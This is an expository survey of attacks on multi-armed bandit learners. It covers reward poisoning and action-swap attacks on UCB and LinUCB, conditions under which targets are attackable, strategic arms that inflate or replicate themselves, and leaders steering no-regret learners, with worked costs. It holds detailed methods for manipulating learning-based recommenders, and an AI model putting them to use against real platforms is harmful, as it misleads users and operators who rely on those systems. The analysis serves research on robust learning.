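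An attacker who doesn't know the target's mean has to estimate it from the genuine records in the log. Zeng and colleagues use a cautious estimate that subtracts 2β from the target's average. In their film experiments, each arm starts with five genuine records, which makes 2β almost 2, or nearly twice the range of the rewards. This always puts the estimate at the bottom of the range, so the attacker would have to manipulate the data as much for a popular target as for the least popular one possible.

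Their main test used a target near the bottom, the film *Glitter*, which had 11 positive ratings out of 669. The learner chose it in every round after launch, in every repetition. For comparison, they ran an attack that only suppressed rivals and kept all rewards within the permitted range. Under that attack, the learner was still choosing other films almost half the time after a million rounds.

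They suggest the result helps explain why real manipulation so often takes the form of promotion. Researchers have found Amazon sellers paying for five-star reviews of their own products, whereas most earlier theory was about pushing competitors down.

### Paying the learner openly

A party that wants to influence a learner can also offer it money. Economists call this party the principal and the learner the agent. In each round, the principal announces a payment for choosing a particular action, and the agent adds the payment to what it expects to earn from that action.

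Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*, study an agent that knows its own rewards. The smallest payment that makes it choose the target is the gap between its best action's reward and the target's, plus a tiny amount to break the tie. Liu and Ratliff (2025), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, replace this agent with one that is still learning and goes by its empirical means. The payment then has to cover

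highest empirical mean − target's empirical mean

For a UCB learner, the payment has to cover the difference between the highest index and the target's index instead. This can change which action needs a payment. In the first worked example, arm B had the lower mean but the higher index in round 101. A learner that compares only means would need a payment of 0.20 to choose B, while the UCB learner chooses B without a payment but would need 0.139 to stay with A.

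A principal can get a UCB learner to keep choosing a worse arm by offering a fixed payment for that arm every round. If the target arm's mean reward is lower by a gap g and the payment p is larger than g, the learner behaves as if the target were better by p − g. Over T rounds, it tries the other arm about c² ln T / (p − g)² times and chooses the target the rest of the time.

The payment doesn't enter the learner's record in these models, so the learner's estimates stay accurate and the principal has to pay in every round. With a gap of 0.1, the payments add up to more than 100,000 over a million rounds. With c = √2, a hidden attacker who can lower a single reward by any amount would get nearly the same behaviour by changing rewards by about 5 in total. The attacker's total is so much smaller because the learner unknowingly loses 0.1 per round, a loss the principal would have to make up.

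Open payments can be cheap when the learner has little reason to refuse. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023), each player uses a learning rule whose average regret goes to zero. A principal can steer the players to a chosen pure Nash equilibrium, where each player's action is already a best response to the others', with an average payment that also goes to zero. In *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (2025), the principal runs UCB itself and pays an agent that would otherwise always choose the arm with the highest empirical mean. When UCB selects a different arm, the principal pays the difference between the two arms' empirical means, and the total payment grows more slowly than T.

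The principal usually has to discover the right payment by trial and error. If the agent knows its rewards and always responds the same way, the principal can use binary search. It repeatedly offers a payment halfway between the highest one the agent has refused and the lowest one it has accepted. Scheid and colleagues show that the principal needs about log₂ T offers per action, or 20 for a million rounds, to estimate the minimum payment to within 2/T. The search is harder if the agent is still learning, because its empirical means keep shifting and the principal can't see them. Liu and Ratliff designed a search that tolerates these shifts. It loses an amount of order √(KT ln(KT)) over the whole run, compared with a principal who always knows the smallest sufficient payment. If the agent also explores occasionally on its own, it may refuse an offer that was high enough. The principal then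 has to repeat its tests, and the loss rises to order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

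## Targets that cannot be reached cheaply

An attacker who can replace the recorded rewards with any values can make a UCB learner settle on any arm with only a small total change to the rewards. If the attacker has less control over the rewards, or if the learner uses one arm's rewards to judge another, a small total change is not enough to reach some targets.

### Swapping the learner's choice

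*Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) studies an attacker that can replace the learner's chosen arm with another but cannot alter the rewards. The learner receives a reward drawn from the substitute arm and records it under the arm it chose. The attack cost is the number of rounds in which the attacker makes a swap.

An attacker who knows the arms' true means can leave the target alone and substitute the worst arm whenever the learner picks any other arm. The average reward the learner records for each non-target arm then approaches the worst arm's mean, which corresponds to the punishment payoff in a game. If the target's true mean exceeds the worst arm's mean by g, the learner pulls each non-target arm only about c² ln T / g² times.

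Liu and Lai assume that the attacker doesn't know the means. Their attacker records each reward under the arm that actually produced it. When the learner picks an arm other than the target, the attacker substitutes the arm with the smallest lower confidence bound, whereas UCB picks the arm with the largest upper bound. The lower bound is the average of the rewards the attacker has recorded for the arm minus β(N), the error allowance from Jun and colleagues' attack, where N now counts those rewards. An arm with few rewards has a wide interval and might be the worst, so the attacker tries it. If an arm's mean is Δ above the worst arm's, then with high probability the attacker stops sending pulls to it after about (8σ² / Δ²) · ln(π²KT² / 3δ) rewards from that arm, where K is the number of arms and δ the accepted failure probability. Almost all later swaps go to the worst arm, and the total number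 of swaps grows only as ln T.

In one simulation with ten arms, the target arm had a mean of 0.2. Eight arms had higher means, and one had a lower mean of 0.1. The attacker still made the learner pull the target very often over ten million rounds.

### When the target is the worst arm

Suppose arms A, B and C have means of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, σ is 0.1, and the learner uses c = 3σ = 0.3 for a million rounds. An attacker who knows the means can steer the learner to B by replacing every pull of A with a pull of C. A then appears to have a mean of 0.2, which is 0.3 below B's, so the learner chooses A about 14 times and the attacker makes about 14 swaps. An attacker who doesn't know the means makes at most 287 swaps with probability at least 90%, by Liu and Lai's bound.

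If the target is C, the attacker has no arm with a lower mean reward to substitute for A and B. If it replaces every pull of A and B with a pull of C, all three arms appear to average 0.2, and the learner divides its pulls evenly among them.

Liu and Lai proved that an attacker cannot make the worst arm a successful target if its number of swaps grows only as ln T. No matter how the attacker uses those swaps, the learner pulls other arms at least on the order of T^α times, for an exponent α below 9/(64K). This bound is very weak in practice. With K = 3 arms, α is less than 0.047, so T^α is still below 2 after a million rounds.

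Without noise, comparing the indices gives a much stronger limit. The only way to make C look better than the others is to swap some pulls of C itself for a better arm. After s such swaps, C's mean is at most sΔ/N above its true value, where N is C's pull count and Δ is the best arm's lead over C. No rival's mean can be below C's true mean, so when the learner last pulls C, a rival with n pulls must satisfy

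c · √(ln t / n) ≤ sΔ / N + c · √(ln t / N)

With s = 100 in the example, C gets at most about 37% of the rounds. If s grows only as ln T, this share falls towards one third as the run gets longer.

A larger budget does work. The attacker can swap a small, constant share of C's pulls for A, which keeps C's mean above 0.2 by some amount h, and swap every pull of A or B for C. This takes about

hT / Δ + (K − 1) · c² ln T / h²

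swaps in total. It is the same trade-off between promotion and suppression that an attacker with false records faces when its target is at the bottom of the reward range, and the cheapest h again gives a total of order T^(2/3) · (ln T)^(1/3). The table shows the results for the example.

| Target and method | Target's recorded mean | Rivals' recorded mean | Rounds on the target | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
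| B, with A swapped for C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 999,970 | 14 |
| C, with A and B swapped for C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 333,000 | 667,000 |
| C, also with 2.4% of its own pulls swapped for A | 0.214 | 0.2 | 990,000 | 34,000 |

So the worst arm is not strictly unreachable, but here it costs over two thousand times as much as the arm just above it.

### Learners that share information between arms

In an ordinary bandit problem, a reward from one arm says nothing about the others. This is wasteful when the arms have known features in common, as news articles or films do. LinUCB is a version of UCB for such problems. It describes each arm by a list of numbers x, its feature vector, and assumes that the arm's expected reward is x · θ*, the sum of the features multiplied by a common list of unknown weights θ*. The learner estimates these weights from all its rewards together, using a form of linear regression. The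 index of an arm is then

x · (estimated weights) + a · √(xᵀ M⁻¹ x)

The factor a grows roughly as √(ln t). The matrix M is the sum of x xᵀ over all pulls so far, plus a small constant λ on the diagonal. If each arm has a single feature that no other arm shares, the diagonal of M holds each arm's pull count plus λ, and the second term is close to the usual exploration bonus.

In general, the bonus depends on which combinations of features the learner has tried. Suppose λ = 1 and the learner has pulled an arm with features (0, 1) a thousand times and nothing else. The square root is 0.03 for that arm but 1.00 for an arm with features (1, 2), because the learner has a precise estimate of the second feature's weight but no data on the first's.

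### What truthful rewards rule out

Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, found that even a plain LinUCB learner is protected in some of these problems. Their attacker has the same powers as Jun and colleagues' attacker, and its cost is measured the same way. They call a problem attackable for a given target if, against every learner whose average regret goes to zero, some attack makes the learner pull the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T.

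Such an attacker can't keep changing the target's rewards to promote it, because the total change would grow in proportion to T. The learner therefore ends up with an accurate estimate of the target's reward, and any false weights the attacker induces it to learn must agree with that estimate. In a linear bandit problem, this also restricts the estimates the attacker can induce for other arms, whereas in an ordinary one it does not.

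The condition of Wang and colleagues asks whether any suitable false weights exist. It looks for weights θ̃, no larger than a fixed bound, and the largest number ε such that

x_target · θ̃ = x_target · θ*

x_target · θ̃ ≥ x · θ̃ + ε for the features x of every rival

The problem is attackable if and only if the largest ε is above zero. Finding this ε is a convex quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly.

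Their example has three arms and true weights (1, 1), with arm 1 as the target. False weights that keep arm 1's reward at 1 must have the form (v, 1), for any v the attacker chooses.

| Arm | Features | True reward | Reward under false weights (v, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (target) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 3 | 2 + v |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 − v |

If arm 3 is absent, the attacker can choose v = −2. Arm 2 then appears to pay 0, and the target looks best by 1. But with arm 3 present, the false rewards of arms 2 and 3 always add up to 4. At least one of them is 2 or more, so no choice of v makes the target look best. (The theorem assumes vectors of length at most 1, and dividing all the numbers by 10 achieves this without changing the conclusion.)

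Arm 3 prevents the attack even though its true reward is no higher than the target's. The features of arms 2 and 3 average to (0, 2), which is twice the target's features, so a learner that correctly estimates the target's reward as 1 must estimate an average reward of 2 for the other two arms. If we ignore the bound on the size of the weights, linear programming duality gives a general rule. An attack is impossible exactly when some weighted average of the rivals' features is a multiple of the target's features, and the target's true reward implies that the same average of the rivals' rewards is at least as high as the target's.

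Whether the three arms are attackable also depends on the true weights. If those were (1, −1), the target's reward would be −1 and the average reward of the other two arms would be −2. The attacker could then use false weights of (0, −1), and the same three arms would be attackable.

The exploration bonus doesn't help the attacker avoid the condition. A target that the learner pulls almost all the time has a bonus close to zero, while competing actions have larger ones. The target can therefore remain the learner's choice only if its estimated reward is strictly higher than theirs. Wang and colleagues use this comparison to prove that no attack of sublinear cost succeeds against LinUCB when the largest ε is zero or negative.

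This protection applies to one target, not to the learner's rewards in general. In the three-arm example, an attacker can still promote arm 3, which gives the learner as low a reward as arm 1. False weights of (−1, 0) keep arm 3's reward at 1 while making arm 1's reward appear to be 0 and arm 2's appear to be −1. An attacker who only wants to do damage could therefore do as much by targeting arm 3 instead of arm 1.

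The attacker doesn't need to know the true weights in advance. In the attack by Wang and colleagues, it first replaces all rewards for about √T rounds with ones that make the target look best. The learner then pulls the target often, so the attacker sees the target's genuine rewards and can test the condition. If the test succeeds, the attacker makes one large correction to the target's record to cancel the earlier false rewards, and then stops changing the target's rewards. The total change in rewards needed against LinUCB is of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with ln T or less for attacks on ordinary UCB.

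*Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) studies learners that share information across actions through a smooth function instead of a linear one. It gives sufficient conditions for an attack to succeed with a small budget, but describes finding necessary conditions as difficult.

### Separate weights for each arm

The contextual version of LinUCB lacks this protection. Its features describe the current user instead of the arm, and the learner estimates separate weights for each arm, so a false reward for one arm doesn't change the estimates for the others. Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, proved that when rewards are between 0 and 1, an attacker who changes rewards can reach any target in this model with a total change that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

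A geometric limit applies again if the attacker controls only the features that the learner sees for a single user. Garcelon and colleagues showed that the attacker can then get LinUCB to choose the target exactly when some plausible weights for the target lie outside the convex hull of the other arms' plausible weights, meaning that no weighted average of the other arms' plausible weights equals them. Plausible weights are those within the learner's confidence region, which is larger for an arm with little data, so here the learner's optimism can help the attacker. In their simulations, the learner showed the attacked user their worst arm 88% of the time on synthetic data and over 99.9% of the time on joke and film ratings. The total change to the features grew linearly with the number of rounds, since the attacker had to keep altering them.

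Swapping arms also works in the contextual model, again with an exception for the worst arm. *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2021) assumes that the target is never the worst arm for any user. Because the worst arm differs from user to user, always substituting it would generally produce rewards that are not linear in the features. The attacker instead chooses at random between the target and the worst arm, with probabilities that make every rival appear to yield a fixed fraction of the target's reward. On synthetic data with ten arms and a million rounds, LinUCB pulled the target about 8,700 times without an attack, 981,000 times when the attacker knew the weights, and 916,000 times when it had to estimate them.

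### Choosing sets of arms

In a combinatorial bandit problem, the learner chooses a set of basic arms each round and sees the result for each arm in that set. For example, a navigation app chooses a route, which is a set of roads. The usual algorithm, CUCB, keeps an optimistic estimate for every basic arm and picks the set that is best according to those estimates.

*Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a test for whether an attacker can force a particular set. The test keeps the basic arms in the target set at their true means and gives all others the worst permitted value. If the target set is then strictly the best choice, an attack can succeed at sublinear cost, and at a cost of order ln T against CUCB. If another set is better, some learner will choose the target in at most half the rounds against any attack with sublinear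 cost. The cost must also grow at most polynomially in the number of basic arms, because there can be so many possible sets that attacking each one separately would take longer than the whole run.

Suppose each road has a delay between 0 and 1, and the target route uses three roads with a mean delay of 0.8 each, or 2.4 in total. A rival route that uses two other roads can appear to take at most 2, so the attacker can't make the target look faster. If the target's roads had a mean delay of 0.6 each, its total would be 1.8 and the attack would work. The limit on a single road's delay restricts the attacker in the same way as the lowest permitted reward does when an attacker adds false records.

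Balasubramanian and colleagues tested 100 unreachable routes in a network of 1,892 nodes taken from the photo site Flickr. The cost of the attack grew linearly, while the number of times the learner chose the target stayed almost constant. This protection is absent when the learner is looking for a minimum spanning tree, which connects every node in a network at the lowest total cost. All spanning trees of a network have the same number of links, so any alternative replaces some of the target's links with an equal number that the attack makes appear to have the maximum cost. Apart from ties, every tree is therefore a possible target.

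How much manipulation an attack requires can also depend on whether the attacker knows the arms' mean rewards. Balasubramanian and colleagues constructed a problem with n candidate targets, only one of which passes the test. An attacker who knows the means can go straight to that target, but one who doesn't has to try the candidates in turn. Steering CUCB to one candidate requires false bad results for basic arms that belong to the others. Before trying the next candidate, the attacker has to give those arms enough good results to outweigh the bad ones, which takes many times longer with each new candidate. The total manipulation required therefore grows exponentially with n.

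### Decisions with several steps

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the linear condition to problems where each action also affects the learner's next situation. The target is a policy, which specifies an action for every situation. The attacker needs false weights that leave the rewards along the target policy unchanged but make each of its actions look better than any alternative, counting later rewards. An attack can succeed with total tampering that grows sublinearly over time if and only if some false weights do this by a positive margin. With only one step, the condition reduces to that of Wang and colleagues.

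The condition was tested on three simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run backwards instead of forwards. The tasks aren't linear, so a neural network first learned an approximate linear description of each, which varied between training runs. Where the condition predicted that an attack would work, the learner adopted the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. Where it predicted failure, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases and succeeded in the rest. The theorem gives no guarantee for tasks that are only approximately linear.

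## Arms and followers that manage what a UCB learner sees

In many applications, the arms are people or firms that want the learner to choose them. A restaurant that wants an app to recommend it more often can give some customers a free dish to get better ratings. It has less power than an outside attacker because it can influence only its own ratings.

### Arms that inflate their own rewards

In *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019), each arm sees its true reward when pulled and can change it before the learner records it. An arm's changes over the whole run can add up to at most its budget, B. Each arm wants as many pulls as possible and sees only its own history. The learner uses c = 3σ, with ln T in the bonus instead of ln t.

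Suppose arm i's true mean is Δ below the best arm's. Without noise, the best arm's index is always above its mean. After n pulls of arm i, the learner therefore returns to it only if

B/n + c · √(ln T / n) ≥ Δ

Multiplying by n gives

nΔ ≤ B + c · √(n ln T)

The left side is the total shortfall of arm i's genuine rewards relative to the best arm's. The arm's budget covers B of it, and the exploration bonus has to cover the rest. For Δ = 0.1, σ = 0.1 and a million rounds, this limits arm i as follows:

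| Budget B | Most pulls without noise | Bound of Feng and colleagues, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 124 | 1,122 |
| 10 | 290 | 1,122 |
| 100 | 1,420 | 3,003 |
| 1,000 | 11,180 | 30,003 |

With a large budget, the arm gains slightly more than 1/Δ (here, ten) pulls for each extra unit. Inflation adds only a limited number of pulls because each pull also brings a genuine reward, which dilutes the inflated average, just as trap rounds dilute a honeypot. To get half of the million rounds, the arm would need a budget of about 50,000.

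The last column is the larger of 3B/Δ and 81σ² ln T / Δ², plus 3. Feng and colleagues proved that the expected number of pulls is at most this value, however the arms use their budgets. Each pull of a worse arm adds Δ to the learner's regret, so the regret from one such arm is at most about the larger of 3B and 81σ² ln T / Δ. They also proved that when a single worse arm uses its budget optimally, the regret is at least B/2 minus a term of order ln T / Δ. The regret is therefore roughly as large as the budget the arm uses, and the learner's average regret goes to zero as long as the arms' combined budget grows more slowly than T.

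Upper bounds of the same order hold for ε-greedy and Thompson sampling. In simulations with three arms and 10,000 rounds, the regret of all three learners rose roughly in proportion to the budget. Giving the best arm a budget as well made little difference, because the learner pulled that arm so often that the extra reward hardly changed the arm's average.

An outside attacker can control the learner's choice in nearly every round with total reward changes of order ln T, because it can lower the best arm's rewards. Feng and colleagues also show that UCB withstands a single adversary who can raise or lower the rewards of all the other arms but can't lower those of the best arm.

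### Spending everything on the first pull

An arm also has to decide when to spend its budget. Spending early raises its index at once, so the learner pulls it repeatedly. But those pulls shrink the arm's bonus and average the added reward over more observations, while the other arms, which the learner has tried less, still have large bonuses. An arm might therefore do better by waiting until those bonuses have shrunk.

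Feng and colleagues proved that, against a UCB learner, an arm maximizes its pulls by spending its entire budget the first time it is pulled, whatever the other arms do. Their proof compares two runs. Each arm's nth pull yields the same true reward in both, but arm i spends everything on its first pull in one run and follows a different plan in the other. Whenever arm i has had equally many pulls in both runs, the other arms have identical records too, because they see only their own histories and can't react to arm i's plan. Arm i's index depends on how much it has added so far, not on when it added it, so the index is at least as high in the early-spending run. If the learner picks arm i in the other run, it therefore picks arm i in the early-spending run as well, so arm i's pull count never falls behind when it spends early.

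Ratings usually have a maximum, which rules out one enormous addition. The best plan is then to raise every reward to the maximum until the budget runs out. The learner's regret is still of the same order.

### Registering the same arm many times

An arm's owner can exploit the exploration bonus instead of the average. *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (Shin, Lee and Ok, 2021) studies agents who register arms on a platform and receive a share of the rewards those arms earn. An agent may register copies of an arm, for example by uploading the same video under several titles. UCB1 treats each copy as a new arm with no record and explores it separately.

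With c = √2, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, one worse arm receives about 2,490 pulls. By the same balance of indices, a hundred copies of it receive about 246,000 in total, or a quarter of the run, without any false rewards. Shin and colleagues proved that under UCB1 an agent always gains by registering more copies, whatever the other agents register, and that the learner's regret can become linear once the number of worse arms is of order T / ln T. Their remedy is to choose an agent first, using one index for all of its arms together, and then choose one of that agent's arms, so that the agent's copies share one allowance of exploration.

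### Arms that can also slacken

A worker on an online labour platform can put extra effort into a task or save effort by doing it carelessly. Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins (2023), in *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, let each arm raise or lower every reward it delivers. Its effort on a pull is the delivered reward minus the natural one, so effort is negative when the arm slackens. The arm wants many pulls and little total effort. Extra effort produces real value for the learner, unlike the false additions in Feng and colleagues' model.

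At least one arm is honest, meaning that it never delivers less than its natural reward. Let μ_H be the highest natural mean among the honest arms, and μ_i the natural mean of some other arm i. A learner is sharply adaptive if the following holds for every constant α above zero and however the arms behave. If the learner gives arm i at least αT pulls on average, then arm i's expected total effort is at least

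α(μ_H − μ_i)T − o(T)

where o(T) is an amount that grows more slowly than T. An arm with a natural mean of 0.3 that competes with an honest arm at 0.5 must therefore add about 0.2 per pull to keep a fixed share of the rounds. Adding the natural rewards back in, the arm must deliver an average of at least μ_H. A sharply adaptive learner thus collects at least μ_H · T − o(T) in total, even if the strategic arms behave irrationally.

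Esmaeili and colleagues proved that UCB and ε-greedy are both sharply adaptive. For UCB, the reason lies in the last round in which the learner pulls arm i. Suppose the arm has delivered a total of D over N earlier pulls. Its index in that round must be at least as high as the honest arm's, which with high probability is never below μ_H. With c = √2 and ln T in the bonus, this means

D/N + √(2 ln T / N) ≥ μ_H

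so that

D ≥ μ_H · N − √(2N ln T)

The arm's total may fall behind the honest arm's rate by no more than the last term. Over a million rounds, that term is at most about 5,260, no matter when the arm exerts effort.

Now suppose the arm delivers 1 on each of its first 1,000 pulls and nothing afterwards, while μ_H is 0.5. Its total stays at 1,000, so the inequality allows it at most about 2,530 pulls. The surplus from the good period covers 1,000 of the pulls that deliver nothing, and this number grows in proportion to the length of the good period. The arm's exploration bonus accounts for about 530 more.

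Learners that stop exploring lack this property. Explore-then-commit tries every arm for a fixed number of rounds and then pulls the best performer for the rest of the run. Successive elimination permanently discards arms. An arm can work hard until the learner has committed to it or discarded its competitors, and deliver nothing after that.

Feng and colleagues' bound has a factor of 3, which makes it too loose to rule out slackening. It implies only that the arm with a natural mean of 0.3 must make up a third of the 0.2 gap between its mean and 0.5, so the learner could average 0.37 instead of 0.5.

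Competition can push performance well above μ_H. Esmaeili and colleagues show that if at least two arms can reach the highest performance level and everyone knows what that level is, all such arms performing at that level is an equilibrium under UCB. But always performing at its best is not a dominant strategy for an arm, because if the others perform below their best, it does better by delivering just enough to stay ahead of them.

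### Why the honest arm matters

Sharp adaptivity depends on the honest arm having a natural reward distribution that the manipulator can't affect, so that the arm's index remains a reliable lower limit on the reward the manipulator must deliver. A leader in a Stackelberg game faces no such limit, because its strategy determines the follower's payoff from every action. In the two-by-two game, an anticipating leader can hold the follower's payoff to 0.45 by punishing it each time it plays column 2.

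A leader could not punish an honest arm this way, because the arm's punishment payoff is its own mean. If the two-by-two game had a third column that always gave the follower 0.5, the leader could no longer hold the follower's payoff down to 0.45.

If no arm is honest, the arms may be able to keep one another from passing much reward to the learner. In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) study arms that keep any reward they don't pass on. In their example, arm 1 earns 1 per pull and arm 2 earns 0.8. If they compete, arm 1 passes on slightly more than 0.8, gets almost every pull and keeps about 0.2 per round. If both pass on nothing, the learner can't tell them apart and pulls each about half the time, so arm 1 keeps about 0.5 per round and arm 2 about 0.4.

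The arms can enforce the arrangement because each sees which arm the learner pulls. If the learner starts to favour one arm, the other begins passing on its full reward. Braverman and colleagues proved that for any learner with low regret against an adversary, there are games with an approximate equilibrium in which the learner's total reward grows more slowly than T. The learner still has little regret by the usual measure, because no single arm delivered much either. The theorem doesn't cover UCB, which lacks that regret guarantee, but UCB also splits its pulls evenly between two arms that always deliver zero.

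Esmaeili and colleagues assume that arms can't see the learner's other choices, which makes this kind of enforcement difficult. Arms that can talk to each other might get around this restriction. In *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms*, Ben Yahmed and Calauzènes (2024) write that the main difficulty is getting the arms to tell one another the truth.

### A follower that manages the leader's record

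A follower can manipulate a leader that learns by UCB. In Yu and Chen's example where the manipulator moves second, the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first in each cell.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Action 2 | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

Reply 1 is the follower's best reply to either action, but if the follower always plays it, the leader settles on action 1 and the follower gets a payoff of only 0.1. If the follower instead answers action 1 with reply 2, the leader records only 0.1 for that action and settles on action 2, which gives the follower a payoff of 1.

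The leader's rewards from the two actions differ by 0.1 whether or not the follower manipulates, but manipulation reverses which action looks better. With c = √2 and a million rounds, the leader tries the worse-looking action about 2,490 times. A follower that always gives its best reply earns about 102,000, and one that manipulates earns about 998,000. The manipulating follower gives up 0.05 each time the leader tries action 1, or about 125 in total. Manipulation lowers the leader's total from about 300,000 to about 200,000.

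The steering condition applies here with the roles reversed. The leader must get more from the follower's preferred combination than from any other action when the follower replies to that action as harshly as possible. Action 2 with reply 1 gives the leader 0.2, and the harshest reply to action 1 gives it 0.1, so the condition holds. If the harshest reply to action 1 gave the leader 0.25, the threat would be too weak and the follower could get no more than 0.1.

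A follower that sees only its own rewards can't work out the harshest replies, and Yu and Chen conclude that it should give its best reply. In their simulations, a follower that had to learn the leader's payoffs from noisy rewards still gained about 0.3 per round by manipulating.

Manipulation by a follower doesn't always hurt the leader. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) studies a leader that estimates a follower's private cost parameter from past play, while the follower distorts the observations within a limited budget. In one of the paper's examples, the distortion partly cancels a bias in the leader's estimates and so reduces the leader's regret.

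### Two UCB players without manipulation

A follower that is only exploring can also make the leader's record misleading. Yu and Chen proved that the leader's regret can be linear when both players use UCB, even though neither tries to manipulate the other. In their game, the follower keeps a separate record for each leader action.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.95, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.2 |
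| Action 2 | 1, 0.8 | 0, 0.79 |

The Stackelberg outcome is action 2 with reply 1, which gives the leader 1 and the follower 0.8. But after action 2, the follower's rewards from its two replies differ by only 0.01, so at first it uses them almost equally often. The leader gets 1 from reply 1 and 0 from the other, so it records an average of about 0.5 for action 2, whereas it always gets at least 0.9 from action 1.

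With c = √2 for both players, the leader plays action 2 only about 10 · ln T times, or 140 times in a million rounds. For action 2's average to reach 0.95, the follower would have to answer it with reply 1 in 95% of cases, which takes about 240,000 · ln T plays of action 2. Both counts grow with ln T, so a longer run doesn't help. The players settle on action 1 with reply 1, where the leader loses 0.05 per round and the follower loses 0.5.

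Yu and Chen restore convergence by giving the leader a much larger exploration bonus, so that it keeps trying each action until the follower's replies have settled. The square of this bonus scales with 1/ε³, where ε is the smaller of the leader's gap and the follower's smallest gap between replies. In this game ε is 0.01, so 1/ε³ is a million. The leader has to know ε in advance to set the bonus.

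No choice of learning rules avoids the problem in every game. Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*, construct two games that differ only in the follower's payoff for one pair of actions, by an amount of order 1/√T. The players can't reliably detect this difference in T rounds, but it changes the follower's best reply to the leader's first action. In one game, the Stackelberg outcome gives the leader 0.6 and the follower almost nothing. In the other, it gives the leader 0.5 and the follower 0.6. Players who can't tell the games apart behave the same way in both, so in at least one game, at least one player's total falls short of the Stackelberg payoff by an amount proportional to T. This is consistent with Yu and Chen's convergence result, which applies to a fixed game, whose gaps don't shrink as T grows.

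Donahue and colleagues therefore use a weaker benchmark, which allows for small mistakes by the other player. Even by that standard, both players can have linear regret if they use explore-then-commit and the leader finishes exploring first. This is because the leader has judged its actions by the follower's experimental replies. If the leader instead waits for the follower's replies to settle and discards the rewards from before then, both players' regret is of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. No pair of learning rules can guarantee slower growth in every game.

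## What a leader can gain from learners with regret guarantees

UCB's regret guarantee requires each action's mean reward to stay fixed, but a leader can change those means. Other learning rules keep their regret low against any opponent, even one that knows the rule and chooses its actions accordingly. A leader can still gain from some of these learners, but it faces limits that don't apply against UCB.

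### Three properties of a learner

The main results come from Deng and colleagues, and they depend on three properties that a learner may have.

A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, against the same leader actions. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, whatever the leader does.

A no-swap-regret learner meets a stricter condition, which is that its swap regret also grows more slowly than T. Swap regret is the most the learner could have added to its total, in hindsight, by replacing every use of an action with another action, where each action can have its own replacement. For example, it could replace every Left with Mid and every Right with some other action.

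A mean-based learner nearly always plays an action that has done well so far. An action's total is what it would have earned over all past rounds, whether or not the learner played it. If one action's total trails another's by more than γT, the learner plays the trailing action with probability at most γ, where γ tends to zero as T grows. Multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret rule, is mean-based. It plays each action with probability proportional to e^(η × total), where η is the learning rate.

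### What the leader can secure

A leader that knows both players' payoffs can average almost the strong Stackelberg value V against any no-regret learner by breaking the tie in the target's favour. If the target action then gives the follower at least d more than any other action, each response other than the target adds at least d to the learner's regret, so a learner with total regret R makes at most R/d such responses. Deng and colleagues assume that the follower has no weakly dominated action, because otherwise the leader might be unable to create the gap d.

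In the two-by-two game, the leader creates a gap of exactly d by playing row 2 with probability (1 − d) × 10/11. Its total is then at least

(10/11) × (1 − d) × (T − R/d)

This is largest when d = √(R/T). Over 200,000 rounds, a well-tuned multiplicative-weights learner that sees both columns' payoffs has regret of at most about 263. The leader is then guaranteed a total of about 168,900, compared with the 181,818 it would get by earning V in every round. The shortfall is of order √(TR), and Zhang and colleagues proved that this rate is essentially the best possible against learners known only to have regret of order R.

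The result can fail when the leader faces several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two no-regret learners in which the leader averages strictly less than its Stackelberg value. That value is defined for learners who respond with a Nash equilibrium, but no-regret learners may settle into correlated play instead. The leader can still secure a different benchmark that allows for correlated play.

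### A game in which the leader earns far more

Against a mean-based learner, the leader can sometimes exceed V by an amount proportional to T, as in the game with Left, Mid and Right from Deng and colleagues. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the learner's, and 0.1 represents a small number that shrinks as T grows.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
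| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

V is 0. The leader profits only if the learner plays Right and the leader plays Bottom more than half the time. But the learner's best response is then Mid, which gives the leader −2.

Suppose the run lasts 20,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total. The leader plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second.

| Rounds | Leader plays | Learner plays | Leader earns | Totals at the end: Left, Mid, Right |
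|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | Top | Left | 0 | 1,000, −10,000, 0 |
| 10,001 to 11,000 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −9,000, 0 |
| 11,001 to 20,000 | Bottom | Right | 18,000 | −9,000, 0, 0 |

The plan is slightly less profitable against a real multiplicative-weights learner. With η = 0.01, the learner plays Right or Mid in about 700 rounds before it settles on Left, and the leader ends with about 16,300.

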